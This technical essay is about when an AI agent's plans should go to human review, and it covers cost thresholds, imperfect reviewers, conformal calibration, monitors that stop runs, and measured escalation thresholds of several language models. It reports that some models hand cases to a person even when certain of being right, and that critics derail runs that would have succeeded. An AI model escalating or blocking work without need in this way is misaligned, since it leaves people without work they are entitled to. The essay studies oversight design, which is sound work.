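If reviewing the invoice plan takes €15 of a clerk's time and a failed plan costs €100, the threshold is a failure probability of 0.15. Under the product estimate of 0.265, running the plan unreviewed costs €26.50 on average, so it should wait for approval. Under the shared-cause estimate of 0.098, the average cost is €9.80, which is less than the cost of the review, so the plan should run without approval.

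L should include only what the review would save. If a failure costs €120 but a clerk would need €20 of time to do the job by hand after stopping the plan, L is €100.

This is a version of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970 for programs that sort items into categories. In its usual form, the rule assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a loss of λ to declining to answer, and the program declines if its best answer has a probability below 1 − λ. Lin and colleagues apply the rule to agents by using the estimated probability that the whole run will succeed. In the invoice example, λ is 0.15, so the agent continues only if the plan's estimated success probability is at least 0.85.

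*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a more general threshold, which also allows for the cost of a correct answer:

(cost of declining − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of a wrong answer − cost of a correct answer)

Costs that arise in every case cancel out. If the agent spends €2 on computing before anyone decides whether to review the plan, the three costs are €17, €2 and €102, and the threshold is still 0.15.

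The same paper objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice. But the decision often doesn't need an exact probability, because it is enough to know which side of the threshold the probability is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. For the invoice plan with the shared cause, counting joint failures gives a range of 0.06 to 0.10, which is enough because all of it is below the threshold of 0.15.

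The threshold has to change with the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls it "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". The table shows the decision for the invoice plan if a review always costs €15.

| Cost of a failure | Threshold | Decision at 0.265 (product estimate) | Decision at 0.098 (shared-cause estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 0.30 | Run | Run |
| €100 | 0.15 | Review | Run |
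| €500 | 0.03 | Review | Review |

If a company's refunds range from €10 to €10,000, it shouldn't use one probability threshold for all of them. It should compare U × L with c for each plan.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same threshold for language-model agents and prove that a systematic bias in the estimates raises the expected cost. Suppose an agent's estimates of success are 0.10 too high. A plan with a true failure probability of 0.24 then appears to have a failure probability of 0.14, so it runs without approval, at an average cost of €24 instead of €15. The bias adds no cost for a plan with a true failure probability of 0.05 or 0.40, because the decision stays the same. The total cost of the bias therefore depends on how many plans have a true failure probability between 0.15 and 0.25.

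### Thresholds that language models use by default

An operator could let the agent decide when to ask for help. The agent would then apply its own threshold, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured such thresholds for eight models.

The test cases came from records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. Each case came with a hint about the accuracy (for example, 91 per cent) of a simple prediction rule on cases of that kind. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The basic prompt did not mention costs.

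The researchers fitted a line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which that model would pass on half of its cases. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio L/c that would justify this accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy at which the model passes on half of its cases | Ratio of error cost to review cost that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
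| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

According to the fitted line, a model with a value over 100 per cent would pass most cases on for review even if it were certain to be right. The invoice example has a cost ratio of 6.7, which only Mistral Small 24B happens to match. GPT-5-mini would accept an average loss of up to €47 to avoid a €15 review. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold, and the thresholds of the two GPT-5 models differ by 38 percentage points.

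The models also misjudged their own accuracy. The researchers left out the hint and worked out which stated accuracy would have led the models to pass cases on at the same rate. These implied estimates averaged between 76 and 97 per cent, while the models' actual accuracy averaged between 75 and 80 per cent. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80 per cent was close to its actual 78 per cent, but its estimates were 38 points too low for some loan applications and 27 points too high for some comments.

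Some models did better when the prompt stated how bad each outcome was. The researchers told two of them that a wrong answer was four times as bad as passing the case on, so the right threshold was an accuracy of 75 per cent. The table shows how often each model then made the better choice.

| | Basic prompt | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
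| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it had both the costs and time to reason about them. The researchers then trained it on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost and compared it with the cost of a review. After that it made the right choice almost every time, even for films, which the training had left out.

This success is weak evidence of how well a trained agent would judge its own plans, because the prompt already contained the probability. Without the hint, the trained model made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and its share of right choices fell to about 84 per cent. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters most, that share fell to between 48 and 68 per cent. A line of ordinary code can compare U × L with c without training, but estimating U is hard, and the agent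 may not be the best source for the estimate. *Removable Defects* cites a 2016 result by Cortes and colleagues that, for a predictor of limited flexibility, the best rule for handing cases over is not always a cutoff on the predictor's own confidence.

All these tasks were single yes-or-no predictions with known, fixed costs. The thresholds might differ for a six-step plan, so an operator who relies on an agent's own requests for help should measure the thresholds on the agent's actual work.

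### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers approve some failing plans and reject some good ones. Let d be the detection rate, the share of failing plans that the reviewer stops. Let f be the false-rejection rate, the share of good plans that the reviewer rejects, and V the value lost each time that happens. Review then pays when:

U × d × L > c + (1 − U) × f × V

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents on average. The right side is the cost of the review plus the average loss from rejecting good plans. Solving for U gives the threshold:

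U > (c + f × V) / (d × L + f × V)

If the reviewer makes no mistakes, d is 1, f is 0, and the threshold is c/L again. If the reviewer stops only 60 per cent of failing plans but never rejects a good one, the threshold rises from 0.15 to 15/60, or 0.25. The plan still goes to review under the product estimate of 0.265 and runs without review under the shared-cause estimate of 0.098.

The case for review at 0.265 is now weak, though, because the reviewer costs €15 and prevents an average loss of €15.90. Suppose the reviewer also rejects 5 per cent of good plans, and each of these rejections costs €60 because the customer waits longer and a clerk has to redo the work. The threshold is then 18/63, or 0.286, so the plan runs without review even under the product estimate.

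| Share of failing plans the reviewer stops | Threshold with no false rejections | Threshold with 5 per cent false rejections at €60 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.217 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.286 |
| 40% | 0.375 | 0.419 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.783 |

A less attentive reviewer should therefore see fewer plans. If the detection rate falls below c/L, here 15 per cent, the threshold rises above 1 and no plan is worth reviewing. An operator who assumes a perfect reviewer will send too many plans for review, so the operator should estimate both error rates by observing the actual reviewers.

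Doctors use the same formula to decide whether a disease is likely enough to justify a test that misses some sick patients and raises false alarms about some healthy ones. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives a threshold with the same form, in which the test's sensitivity replaces d and its false-positive rate replaces f. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced this threshold and a higher one, above which the doctor should treat the patient without testing.

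For agents, the equivalent of treating without a test is rejecting the plan without a review. This is cheaper than reviewing it when:

U > ((1 − f) × V − c) / ((1 − f) × V + (1 − d) × L)

With a detection rate of 0.60, a false-rejection rate of 0.05 and V at €60, the upper threshold is 42/97, or 0.433. Plans with a failure probability below 0.286 should run, those between 0.286 and 0.433 should go to the reviewer, and those above 0.433 should go back to the agent or to a clerk. With a perfect reviewer, the review range is much wider, from 0.15 to 0.75.

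The detection rate can also differ between kinds of plan. Suppose plans with a heavily amended contract fail with probability 0.30, but the reviewer spots only 30 per cent of those failures because the contracts confuse people too. A review then prevents an average loss of €9, so it isn't worth the €15 it costs. Suppose plans with a simple contract fail with probability 0.20, and the reviewer spots 90 per cent of those failures. Reviewing these plans prevents an average loss of €18, so it is worth doing even though they are less likely to fail. Lin and colleagues describe a family of methods, called learning to defer, that takes this into account. The system hands over a case when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. These are not always the cases where the system is least certain.

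### When harm adds up over the steps

So far, every failed plan has cost the same €100. In many plans, though, each failed step does its own damage. Let qₖ be the failure rate of step k over all runs and hₖ the harm that its failure causes. If the harms simply add up, the expected harm of the plan is:

q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + … + qₙhₙ

This holds no matter how the steps depend on each other, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to add up risk over an agent's actions without assuming independence.

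Suppose a wrong refund costs €120, a wrong ledger entry €40 and a bad email €20, while errors in the first three steps do no damage themselves. Each step fails in 5% of runs, so the expected harm is 0.05 × €180, or €9. This is less than the €15 cost of a review, so the plan should run without one. The product estimate and the shared-cause estimate give the same expected harm, so the operator doesn't have to choose between them. Under either estimate, the company pays for 50 wrong refunds, 50 wrong ledger entries and 50 bad emails in 1,000 runs, a total of €9,000.

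This total is spread over 265 failed runs, at about €34 each, if failures are independent, and over 98 failed runs, at about €90 each, if they share a cause. If harm adds up, an operator who uses L = €100 for both cases overstates the risk from independent failures about threefold.

If the reviewer would miss some failures, the operator multiplies each term by the share of that step's failures that the reviewer would stop. A reviewer who stops 60 per cent of every kind of failure would prevent €5.40 of loss on average.

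The step failure rates must again come from complete runs, not from isolated tests.

The harm from two failed steps isn't always the sum of the harm each would cause alone. A wrong refund may be easy to notice if the ledger shows a different amount, but if the ledger has the same wrong amount, the books balance and nobody looks for the error. The expected harm then depends on how often the two steps fail together, so the operator has to add a term for joint failure.

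Expected harm also doesn't reflect how large a single loss can be. All three losses occur together in about 1 in 25 runs if the agent sometimes opens the wrong record, but in 1 in 8,000 if failures are independent. This difference doesn't matter to a company that processes many refunds of €120. If refunds are large enough to threaten the business, the operator should set a separate limit on the probability of a large loss.

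In a simulation of agents that take 20 actions per run, Zhang and colleagues also gave each run a budget for expected harm. Once a run had used up its budget, the system sent further actions for checking. With the same amount of computing, this raised the share of runs with a serious failure from 7.0 to 11.8 per cent. The budget often ran out late in the run, so the system used its checks on whatever came next, including harmless actions. Adding up expected harm is a sound way to judge a whole plan in advance, but the running total is a poor guide to which action needs checking.

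### When reviewers have limited time

The cost threshold is suitable only if reviewers have time to check every plan that meets it. If an agent proposes 200 plans a day and the reviewers can check 20, the operator should choose the 20 for which review does the most good, so only the ranking matters. Recalibrating the failure probabilities won't change which 20 they review if the plans have equal stakes and their order stays the same.

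The product formula is of little use for deciding which plans need approval if it assumes the same success rate for every step. At 0.95 per step, for example, a longer plan always gets a higher failure probability, so the operator could rank the plans the same way by counting steps.

A ranking should also depend on what is at stake and how long the review takes. The table compares three plans whose steps each have a success rate of 0.95.

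| Plan | Failure probability | Cost of a failure | Expected loss | Review time | Expected loss per minute of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-step market report | 0.460 | €10 | €4.60 | 30 minutes | €0.15 |
| 6-step invoice correction | 0.265 | €100 | €26.50 | 5 minutes | €5.30 |
| 3-step bank transfer | 0.143 | €1,000 | €143 | 40 minutes | €3.60 |

The report ranks first by failure probability, and the transfer ranks first by expected loss. If reviewers' time is scarce and there are many plans of each kind, reviewers should check the invoice corrections first, because a reviewer can check eight in the time it takes to check one transfer. This assumes that reviewers are equally good at spotting failures in all three kinds of plan.

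The simulation by Zhang and colleagues supports basing the risk score on both the probability of failure and the harm it would do. Of the simulated actions, 58 per cent only read information, 28 per cent made changes the agent could undo, and 14 per cent were irreversible. The researchers let actions run in order of increasing risk score and measured the average harm per action as the share allowed to run rose from 10 per cent to 100 per cent. Averaged over that range, the harm per action was 0.0105 when they ranked actions by failure probability, 0.0059 by the harm a failure would do, and 0.0053 by the product of the two.

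They then used several rules to decide which actions to check and how. A check could be a second look, a trial run in a sandbox, or approval by a person. Every rule in the table had the same computing budget. A serious failure is one that does at least 45% of the maximum harm.

| Rule for choosing what to check | Runs with a serious failure | Average harm per run | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
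| Highest failure probability | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Highest harm if wrong | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Highest product of the two | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

CASEL weighs the expected harm that would remain after each kind of check against the resources that check uses, and picks the combination with the lowest total. It does about as well as ranking by the product, with 30 per cent fewer approvals. Some of the advantage of ranking by the product over ranking by failure probability must come from extra human review, because the rules used equal amounts of computing but ranking by the product sent almost twice as many actions to a person.

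The simulation also assumed that human approval removes 96 per cent of the risk of failure. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every check, 21.0 per cent of CASEL runs had a serious failure, though the rule still did better than ranking by failure probability. The results are therefore evidence about how to rank actions, but they don't establish how much harm approval prevents.

Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step's position in the run. Operators should therefore check that a more complex score ranks plans better than plan length does.

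Plans usually arrive one at a time, so the operator can't rank a whole day's plans in advance. The operator can instead set the threshold at the score that 10 per cent of plans from the past few weeks exceeded. That gives 20 reviews a day on average, but even if plans arrive independently, about one day in seven will bring 25 or more. The operator has to decide beforehand whether the extra plans wait until the next day or the ones with the lowest scores run without review.

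The company can check whether it has the right number of reviewers by comparing this threshold with the cost threshold. If reviewers only have time for plans with a failure probability above 0.40, but a review saves money on any plan above 0.15, each extra review of a plan between those thresholds saves between €0 and €25 on average. If reviewers have time for plans down to 0.05, they should leave some time unused, because a €15 review of a plan at 0.05 prevents an average loss of only €5.

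### KnowNo and calibration on whole runs

A threshold based on costs is reliable only if the failure probabilities are accurate. An operator can instead test a score on past cases and choose a threshold that keeps the failure rate below a set limit. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced this approach for language-model planners with a system called KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction, a statistical method whose guarantees hold even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

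At each step, the model lists four possible next actions and adds "an option not listed here". The model scores each option, and KnowNo keeps those that reach a fixed threshold. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Ren and colleagues set the threshold using about 400 example tasks with known correct actions. For each task with several steps, they recorded the lowest score among its correct actions. If the correct actions in a six-step task scored 0.90, 0.85, 0.62, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.91, they recorded 0.62. They then set the threshold so that only a small share of the tasks fell below it. For a failure rate of at most 0.15, the basic method would allow 59 of the 400 tasks below the threshold. Because the 400 tasks might by chance be unusually easy, Ren and colleagues used a stricter version that keeps the failure rate within the limit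 for 99 per cent of possible samples. It allows only about 43 tasks below the threshold.

Using the lowest score in each run avoids the problem of dependence between steps. KnowNo drops the correct action at some step exactly when the lowest score is below the threshold, so each run counts as one example and the operator doesn't need to multiply step probabilities. If the operator instead guaranteed a failure rate of at most 0.05 for each of the six steps separately, the failure rate for the whole plan would only be guaranteed to be at most 0.30, the sum of the six.

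The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- New tasks must come from the same distribution as the examples, and the examples must be independent of each other.
- The person must choose correctly whenever the robot asks. If people made a wrong choice in 5 per cent of runs, the limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.15 to as much as 0.20.
- The robot must be able to carry out the action it selects, and the text given to the model must describe all relevant objects.

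In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. The target was success in 75 per cent of tasks, and the robot succeeded in 74 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 38 per cent without help. But it asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and in 92 per cent of trials. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary work might need less help, but the guarantee covers only the success rate and doesn't limit how often the robot asks. With a weaker model, the robot asks more. In a kitchen task, the rate of asking was 67 per cent with PaLM-2L and 86 per cent with GPT-3.5, while the rate of correct plans was about the same.

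### A guarantee for a fixed threshold

KnowNo needs a list of options at every step. For a company that gives each plan a single risk score, the bound that Zhang and colleagues use in CASEL is a better fit. The operator picks a threshold in advance and looks at n past plans that scored below it and ran without review. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true failure rate of such plans is at most:

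observed failure rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

If δ is 0.05 and n is 1,000, the margin is 0.039. If 100 of the 1,000 plans failed, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 0.139. The same formula works for average harm if every harm is between 0 and 1.

An operator who compares several thresholds must allow for the chance that one of them looks good by luck. With K candidates, the formula uses ln(K/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). Comparing 20 thresholds raises the margin at 1,000 plans from 0.039 to 0.055. Only the plans below a given threshold count towards its n, so strict thresholds need more data. If just 250 of 1,000 plans score below the threshold, the margin for a single fixed threshold is 0.077.

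The margin is larger than necessary when failures are rare. With 100 failures in 1,000 plans, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.139, while an exact calculation for pass-or-fail outcomes gives 0.117. With no failures in 300 plans, the formula gives 0.071 and the exact limit is about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues used 40,000 simulated runs to choose a threshold, and the margin was still about 0.010. That was more than twice the true average harm of the actions that ran directly, so the method rejected harm limits that the system met. The true harm did not exceed the limit in any of their tests.

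The guarantee requires the plans to be independent and to come from the same distribution as future ones. The operator must also fix the scoring method and the list of thresholds before looking at the data. Actions within one run depend on each other, so Zhang and colleagues used one randomly chosen action from each run. If the operator scores whole plans, each plan is already one record.

The guarantee applies to the average over all plans that run, while the cost threshold applies to each plan. Suppose 900 plans have a failure probability of 0.05 and another 100 have one of 0.40, but the score can't tell them apart. The average is 0.085, well below 0.15, so all 1,000 may run. A perfect reviewer who checked the 100 risky plans would save the company €25 on each, or €2,500 in total. The company would need a better score to find those plans, even if the guarantee shows that failures are rare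 overall.

### Stopping a run as evidence builds up

Some failures become visible only after the agent has started. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents LeBet, a method for deciding during a run whether to intervene. A program first uses past runs to learn simple warning rules, such as "the agent repeated an action that had failed". It then checks these rules at every step of a new run and keeps a score that starts at 1. The score rises at each step with a warning and falls at each step without one, and the system intervenes when the score reaches 1/α.

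The calculation treats the score as money in a series of bets. If the odds are fair, a gambler who starts with €1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching €100. Setting α = 0.01 therefore limits the chance of stopping a successful run to 1 per cent, however often the system checks, provided that successful runs produce warnings no more often than the odds assume.

In practice, the chance is higher because some successful runs produce more warnings than that. Chen and colleagues chose settings that allowed this in 10 per cent of the successful training runs. The full guarantee also requires future successful runs to resemble past successful ones, and future failing runs to resemble past failing ones. The learned rules must also change little when the program leaves out any one training run.

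Chen and colleagues tested LeBet on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair tasks, with the small model Ministral 3 8B. They used 180 runs to learn the rules and 120 to evaluate them. LeBet stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, and it cut the text the model read and wrote by 34 per cent. The false-alarm rate of 3 in 22 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 3 to 35 per cent.

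Most of these runs would have failed anyway, so stopping runs at random would have been right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for LeBet. The success rate among the runs that continued rose only from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent.

The method is also slow to react. With the experiment's settings, each warning multiplies the score by about 1.07 and each step without a warning multiplies it by 0.77. Even if every step produced a warning, the score would take 73 steps to reach 100. That may be acceptable for a coding agent that runs for hundreds of steps, but the invoice agent would have issued the refund at step 4.

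## Deciding whether review will help

An approval threshold treats two plans alike if they have the same failure probability and the same stakes. But the benefit of a review also depends on whether anyone can do something about the failure.

Suppose two invoice plans each have a failure probability of 0.30, and a failure costs €100. In the first plan, the customer complained about "last month's invoice", but there were two. Asking her which one she meant costs €2 and prevents nine out of ten failures, which saves €27 on average. In the second plan, the bank may reject the payment for reasons nobody at the company can see. A clerk could spend €15 reviewing that plan and prevent nothing. The heavily amended contracts from the previous section are in between, because the reviewer spots only some of their failures.

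### The value of intervening

The quantity that separates these plans is:

value of intervening = expected outcome with the intervention − expected outcome without it

The expected outcome with the intervention includes its cost. Without any intervention, each plan loses €30 on average. Asking the question reduces the first plan's average loss to €5, made up of €2 for asking and €3 for the remaining failures, so the question is worth €25. Reviewing the second plan raises its average loss to €45, so the review is worth −€15. An intervention is worth making if its value is positive, and if several qualify, the operator should choose the one with the highest value. Lin and colleagues call this value the intervention advantage and argue that an agent's overseers need it more than the probability of failure.

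For a human review, the value follows from the previous section's condition for a reviewer who makes mistakes:

value of review = U × d × L − c − (1 − U) × f × V

As before, U is the failure probability, d and f are the reviewer's detection and false-rejection rates, and L, c and V are the costs of a failure, a review and a wrong rejection. If only U differs between plans, the value of review rises steadily with U, so a suitable threshold on U separates the plans worth reviewing from the rest. A threshold can also work when the other quantities vary, as long as review is worthwhile for every plan above it and none below it.

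A single threshold works poorly when a reviewer can help with only some of the plans above it. A simple fix is to set a separate threshold for each type of plan. If the reviewer never wrongly rejects a plan, a detection rate of 0.90 for simple contracts gives a threshold of about 0.17, and a rate of 0.30 for amended contracts gives 0.50.

### Trying different actions from the same state

The value of intervening is hard to measure because a log shows only the outcome of the action somebody took. If a clerk stopped a plan, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Calibration Is Not Control* by replaying agent runs in simulated environments. They stopped each replay at a chosen point, checked that it matched the original run, and then tried three actions from the same state: continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting.

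Most of their evidence comes from the household tasks in ALFWorld, where the expert was a planning program built into the simulation. A success scored 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for handing over and for each step. The researchers measured regret, which is how far the score of the oversight system's chosen action fell below that of the best of the three actions, on average. They tested the system on 568 states from 84 tasks that it had not seen in training.

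The main experiment changed only what the system learned to predict, and kept the same 26 facts about the run so far, the same kind of statistical model and the same method of setting thresholds. Regret was 0.51 when the model learned to predict whether the agent would fail, and 0.09 when it learned to predict the score after a handover to the expert.

This is because many of the riskiest runs could not be rescued. Among states with a predicted failure probability above 0.7, handing over to the expert was best in 46 per cent and quitting was best in 48 per cent. Both kinds of state occurred across the whole range of predicted probabilities, so no cutoff could separate them. In some of these states the expert could not finish the task, for example because the agent had taken an irreversible action or had too few steps left. This fits the earlier finding that agents in these tasks often undid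 an error but still ran out of steps.

Better calibration doesn't solve this. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 even after the researchers chose new thresholds. Platt scaling kept the scores in the same order, so a threshold could select only the same groups of states as before.

The value of intervening is also not enough to choose between continuing, handing over and quitting. Suppose continuing would score −1.05 on average and handing over −0.90. Handing over is 0.15 better than continuing, but quitting is better than both because it scores 0. A system that predicted the scores for continuing and handing over separately had the lowest regret, 0.07.

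Zhang and colleagues then tested their approach during live runs, using GPT-5.4 instead of the perfect-information expert. On 300 new tasks, a system that handed over when it predicted failure did so in 48 per cent of runs and succeeded in 37 per cent. A system trained on the outcomes of all three actions handed over in 35 per cent of runs and succeeded in 45 per cent. Handing over every time succeeded in only 40 per cent. However, the second system's average score was 0.02, hardly above the −0.01 for quitting at the first opportunity. There is therefore good evidence that it chose its handovers better, but the evidence that this agent was worth running under that scoring is weak.

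The gains were small on reasoning tasks. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on the mathematics questions in GSM8K, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, where the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In both cases, the intervention had the same model work out its answer again. To test whether this weak intervention was the problem, the researchers replaced it with one that always supplied the right answer. The gain on GSM8K rose from about 0.03 to 0.13, but the gain on HotpotQA barely changed. A failure score may therefore be enough if the intervention nearly always works, because the system then only has to estimate how much the agent needs it. A failure score may also appear to be enough if the intervention helps so little that it hardly matters when the system uses it.

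No people took part in these experiments, so the figures don't show how often a clerk could rescue an invoice plan. But a company with a safe copy of its accounting system could use the same method by running a sample of plans there twice, once with a reviewer and once without. In the simulations, trying the extra action roughly doubled the work of collecting data, but in a separate experiment a quarter of the extra trials was enough for 92 per cent of the gain. A company without a copy could choose at random which plans to review, then compare the average outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed plans of each type.

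### Interventions that do harm

An intervention can ruin runs that would have succeeded, so deciding whether it helps means counting those as well as the failing runs it rescues. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model as a critic to monitor an agent and predict whether it would fail. The critic predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. When its predicted failure probability passed 0.6, the system intervened automatically, up to three times per run. One version undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, while the other let the action stand but added a warning to the context.

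The researchers tested each version with and without a calibration correction. In the table, the first number is the agent's percentage success rate without the critic, and the second is its rate with the best of the four combinations.

| Agent | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
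| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

So an accurate critic made most agents worse on the first two benchmarks, and MiniMax-M2.1 much worse. The only clear improvement was 2.8 percentage points on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed.

All the harm the researchers traced came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the agent immediately identified which actor from the series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic objected, the agent started searching, the critic objected to the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With the critic switched on, the share of HotpotQA runs in which MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 per cent.

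With Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA, all six thresholds tested, from 0.4 to 0.9, gave a lower success rate than leaving the agent alone. Even a critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have gained just 4 to 8 points. Running the task twice and keeping the better result could have gained 7 to 11 points, if the system could always tell which result was better. An agent could use this method to calculate a refund, but not to issue one.

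Vasudev and colleagues summarise the trade-off with two rates. The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that succeed with the intervention, and the disruption rate is the share of successful runs that fail with it. Intervening raises the overall success rate if:

failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

Suppose an intervention ruins 10% of the runs that would have succeeded and rescues 40% of those that would have failed. It breaks even when the failure rate without it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. If the invoice plan would fail in 265 of 1,000 runs, the intervention rescues 106 of them and ruins about 74 good ones, a net gain of 32. If the plan would fail in only 98 runs, the intervention rescues about 39 and ruins about 90, a net loss of 51.

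The rule is arithmetic, so it must hold for the runs that supplied the two rates, but rates from a small pilot may not predict the results of later runs. In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, the recovery rate was about 0.12 and the disruption rate about 0.56, which gives a break-even point of 0.82. The agent failed in 89 per cent of the pilot tasks, so the rule predicted a gain, and the larger test showed one. But an agent with an 11 per cent success rate completes only five or six of 50 tasks, so the estimate of the disruption rate is very rough unless the pilot repeats each task several times.

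#### What carries over to human review

This study's interventions were automatic, but the break-even rule also applies to human reviewers. It is a special case of the previous section's threshold for a reviewer who makes mistakes. It assumes that review takes no time or money and that ruining a good plan is as bad as letting a bad one fail.

The measured rates don't apply here. A reviewer who approves a good plan leaves the agent's context unchanged, so the agent has nothing to react to. Review can disrupt a good plan through wrong rejections, mistaken edits, delays, and comments that the agent reads before it continues. A company that lets reviewers send comments back should therefore check whether good plans still succeed afterwards.

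Success rates also leave out one of the main benefits of human approval, which is preventing losses from plans that fail. If a clerk stops a refund to the wrong account, the plan has still failed, so stopping it doesn't count as a recovery, but the company keeps its money. A reviewer with a recovery rate of zero can be worth paying if failed plans are expensive and stopping them is cheap.

### Escalating now or waiting for more evidence

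A system that can intervene at any step also has to decide when. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold for an agent that can hand its task to a more capable decision-maker, which he calls the senior. Let q be the probability that the senior gets the task right, c the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong result, m the number of steps left and k the cost of each one. Handing over costs c + (1 − q)L on average. If the agent's current probability of success is b, finishing alone costs mk + (1 − b)L. Handing over is cheaper when:

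b < q − c/L + mk/L

If the senior is always right and the agent's remaining steps are free, this is the cost-ratio threshold again. For the invoice plan, suppose a handover costs €15, a failure costs €100 and each of the six steps costs €0.50. The agent should then hand over if its probability of success is below 0.83 when the senior is right 95 per cent of the time, or below 0.68 when the senior is right 80 per cent of the time. At the product estimate of 0.735, it should hand over to the more accurate senior but not to the other.

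The senior in this paper is a stronger language model that takes over the task, not a person who approves a plan. The formula also works for a clerk who does the task by hand, as long as c includes the clerk's time. If the clerk only approves or rejects plans, the value-of-review formula is the right one.

The formula assumes that q is the same for every task, but q can be much lower on the tasks where the agent needs help. Shaikh paired a small coding model with a larger one on 257 programming tasks. The larger model solved 81 per cent of all the tasks but only 54 of the 97 that the smaller one failed, so q was 0.56 on those tasks. When the same tasks are hard for both the agent and the expert, the expert's average success rate is likely to overstate the value of asking for help.

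The threshold is also based on a choice between handing over now and never handing over, so it leaves out the option of waiting a step to learn more. In a simulation with 40-step answers, the simple threshold handed over 68 per cent of tasks, most at the first step, and 93.4 per cent of final answers were right. A rule that allowed for the value of waiting handed over only 40 per cent and got 96.0 per cent right at lower cost. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, including a senior of constant quality, but evidence also improved over the course of an answer with the real coding models. The AUROC of the small model's estimated chance of success rose from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end.

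Waiting was harmless in these tests because the junior model was only writing text. An agent that issues refunds can wait without harm only until it issues one.

### Approving the plan or pausing before the refund

Many systems require approval before the agent begins. In the user study *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people could add, rewrite and split the steps of a plan before an agent carried it out. During execution, the agent turned each main step into a specific action and filled in the details. Reviewing a plan before execution can reveal a missing step or a misunderstood request, but not an error in details the agent hasn't filled in yet. For example, the six-step invoice plan includes the steps "find the customer's record" and "issue the refund", but a reviewer can't tell from them whether the agent will open the right record.

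At the other extreme, the agent can ask before every action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code's default mode and Gemini CLI's restricted mode work this way. The reviewer sees every detail but spends most of their time on harmless actions.

Pausing just before the first irreversible step is a compromise. In the invoice plan, the pause comes after step 3, when the agent has found a record, read a contract and computed an amount. Suppose again that the agent opens the wrong record in 4 per cent of runs. Of 1,000 runs, 98 fail, and in about 70 of those the error is already present at the pause. A reviewer who then compares the customer number with the complaint and the amount with the contract has a chance to catch all 70, while one who approved the plan before step 1 could not have seen any of them.

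The pause is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs. A full review costs €15 per run, but stopping all 70 failures would save an average of only €7. If the reviewer needs only €3 of time for the two comparisons and catches 80 per cent of these errors, the check saves an average of €5.60 per run, or €2.60 after its cost.

The pause is more useful if the agent prepares the later steps first. It could draft the ledger entry and the email so that the reviewer sees everything together. Ordinary software could then carry out the approved versions, which would keep the agent from changing them. Only errors in execution, such as a payment that the bank rejects, would remain hidden from the reviewer.

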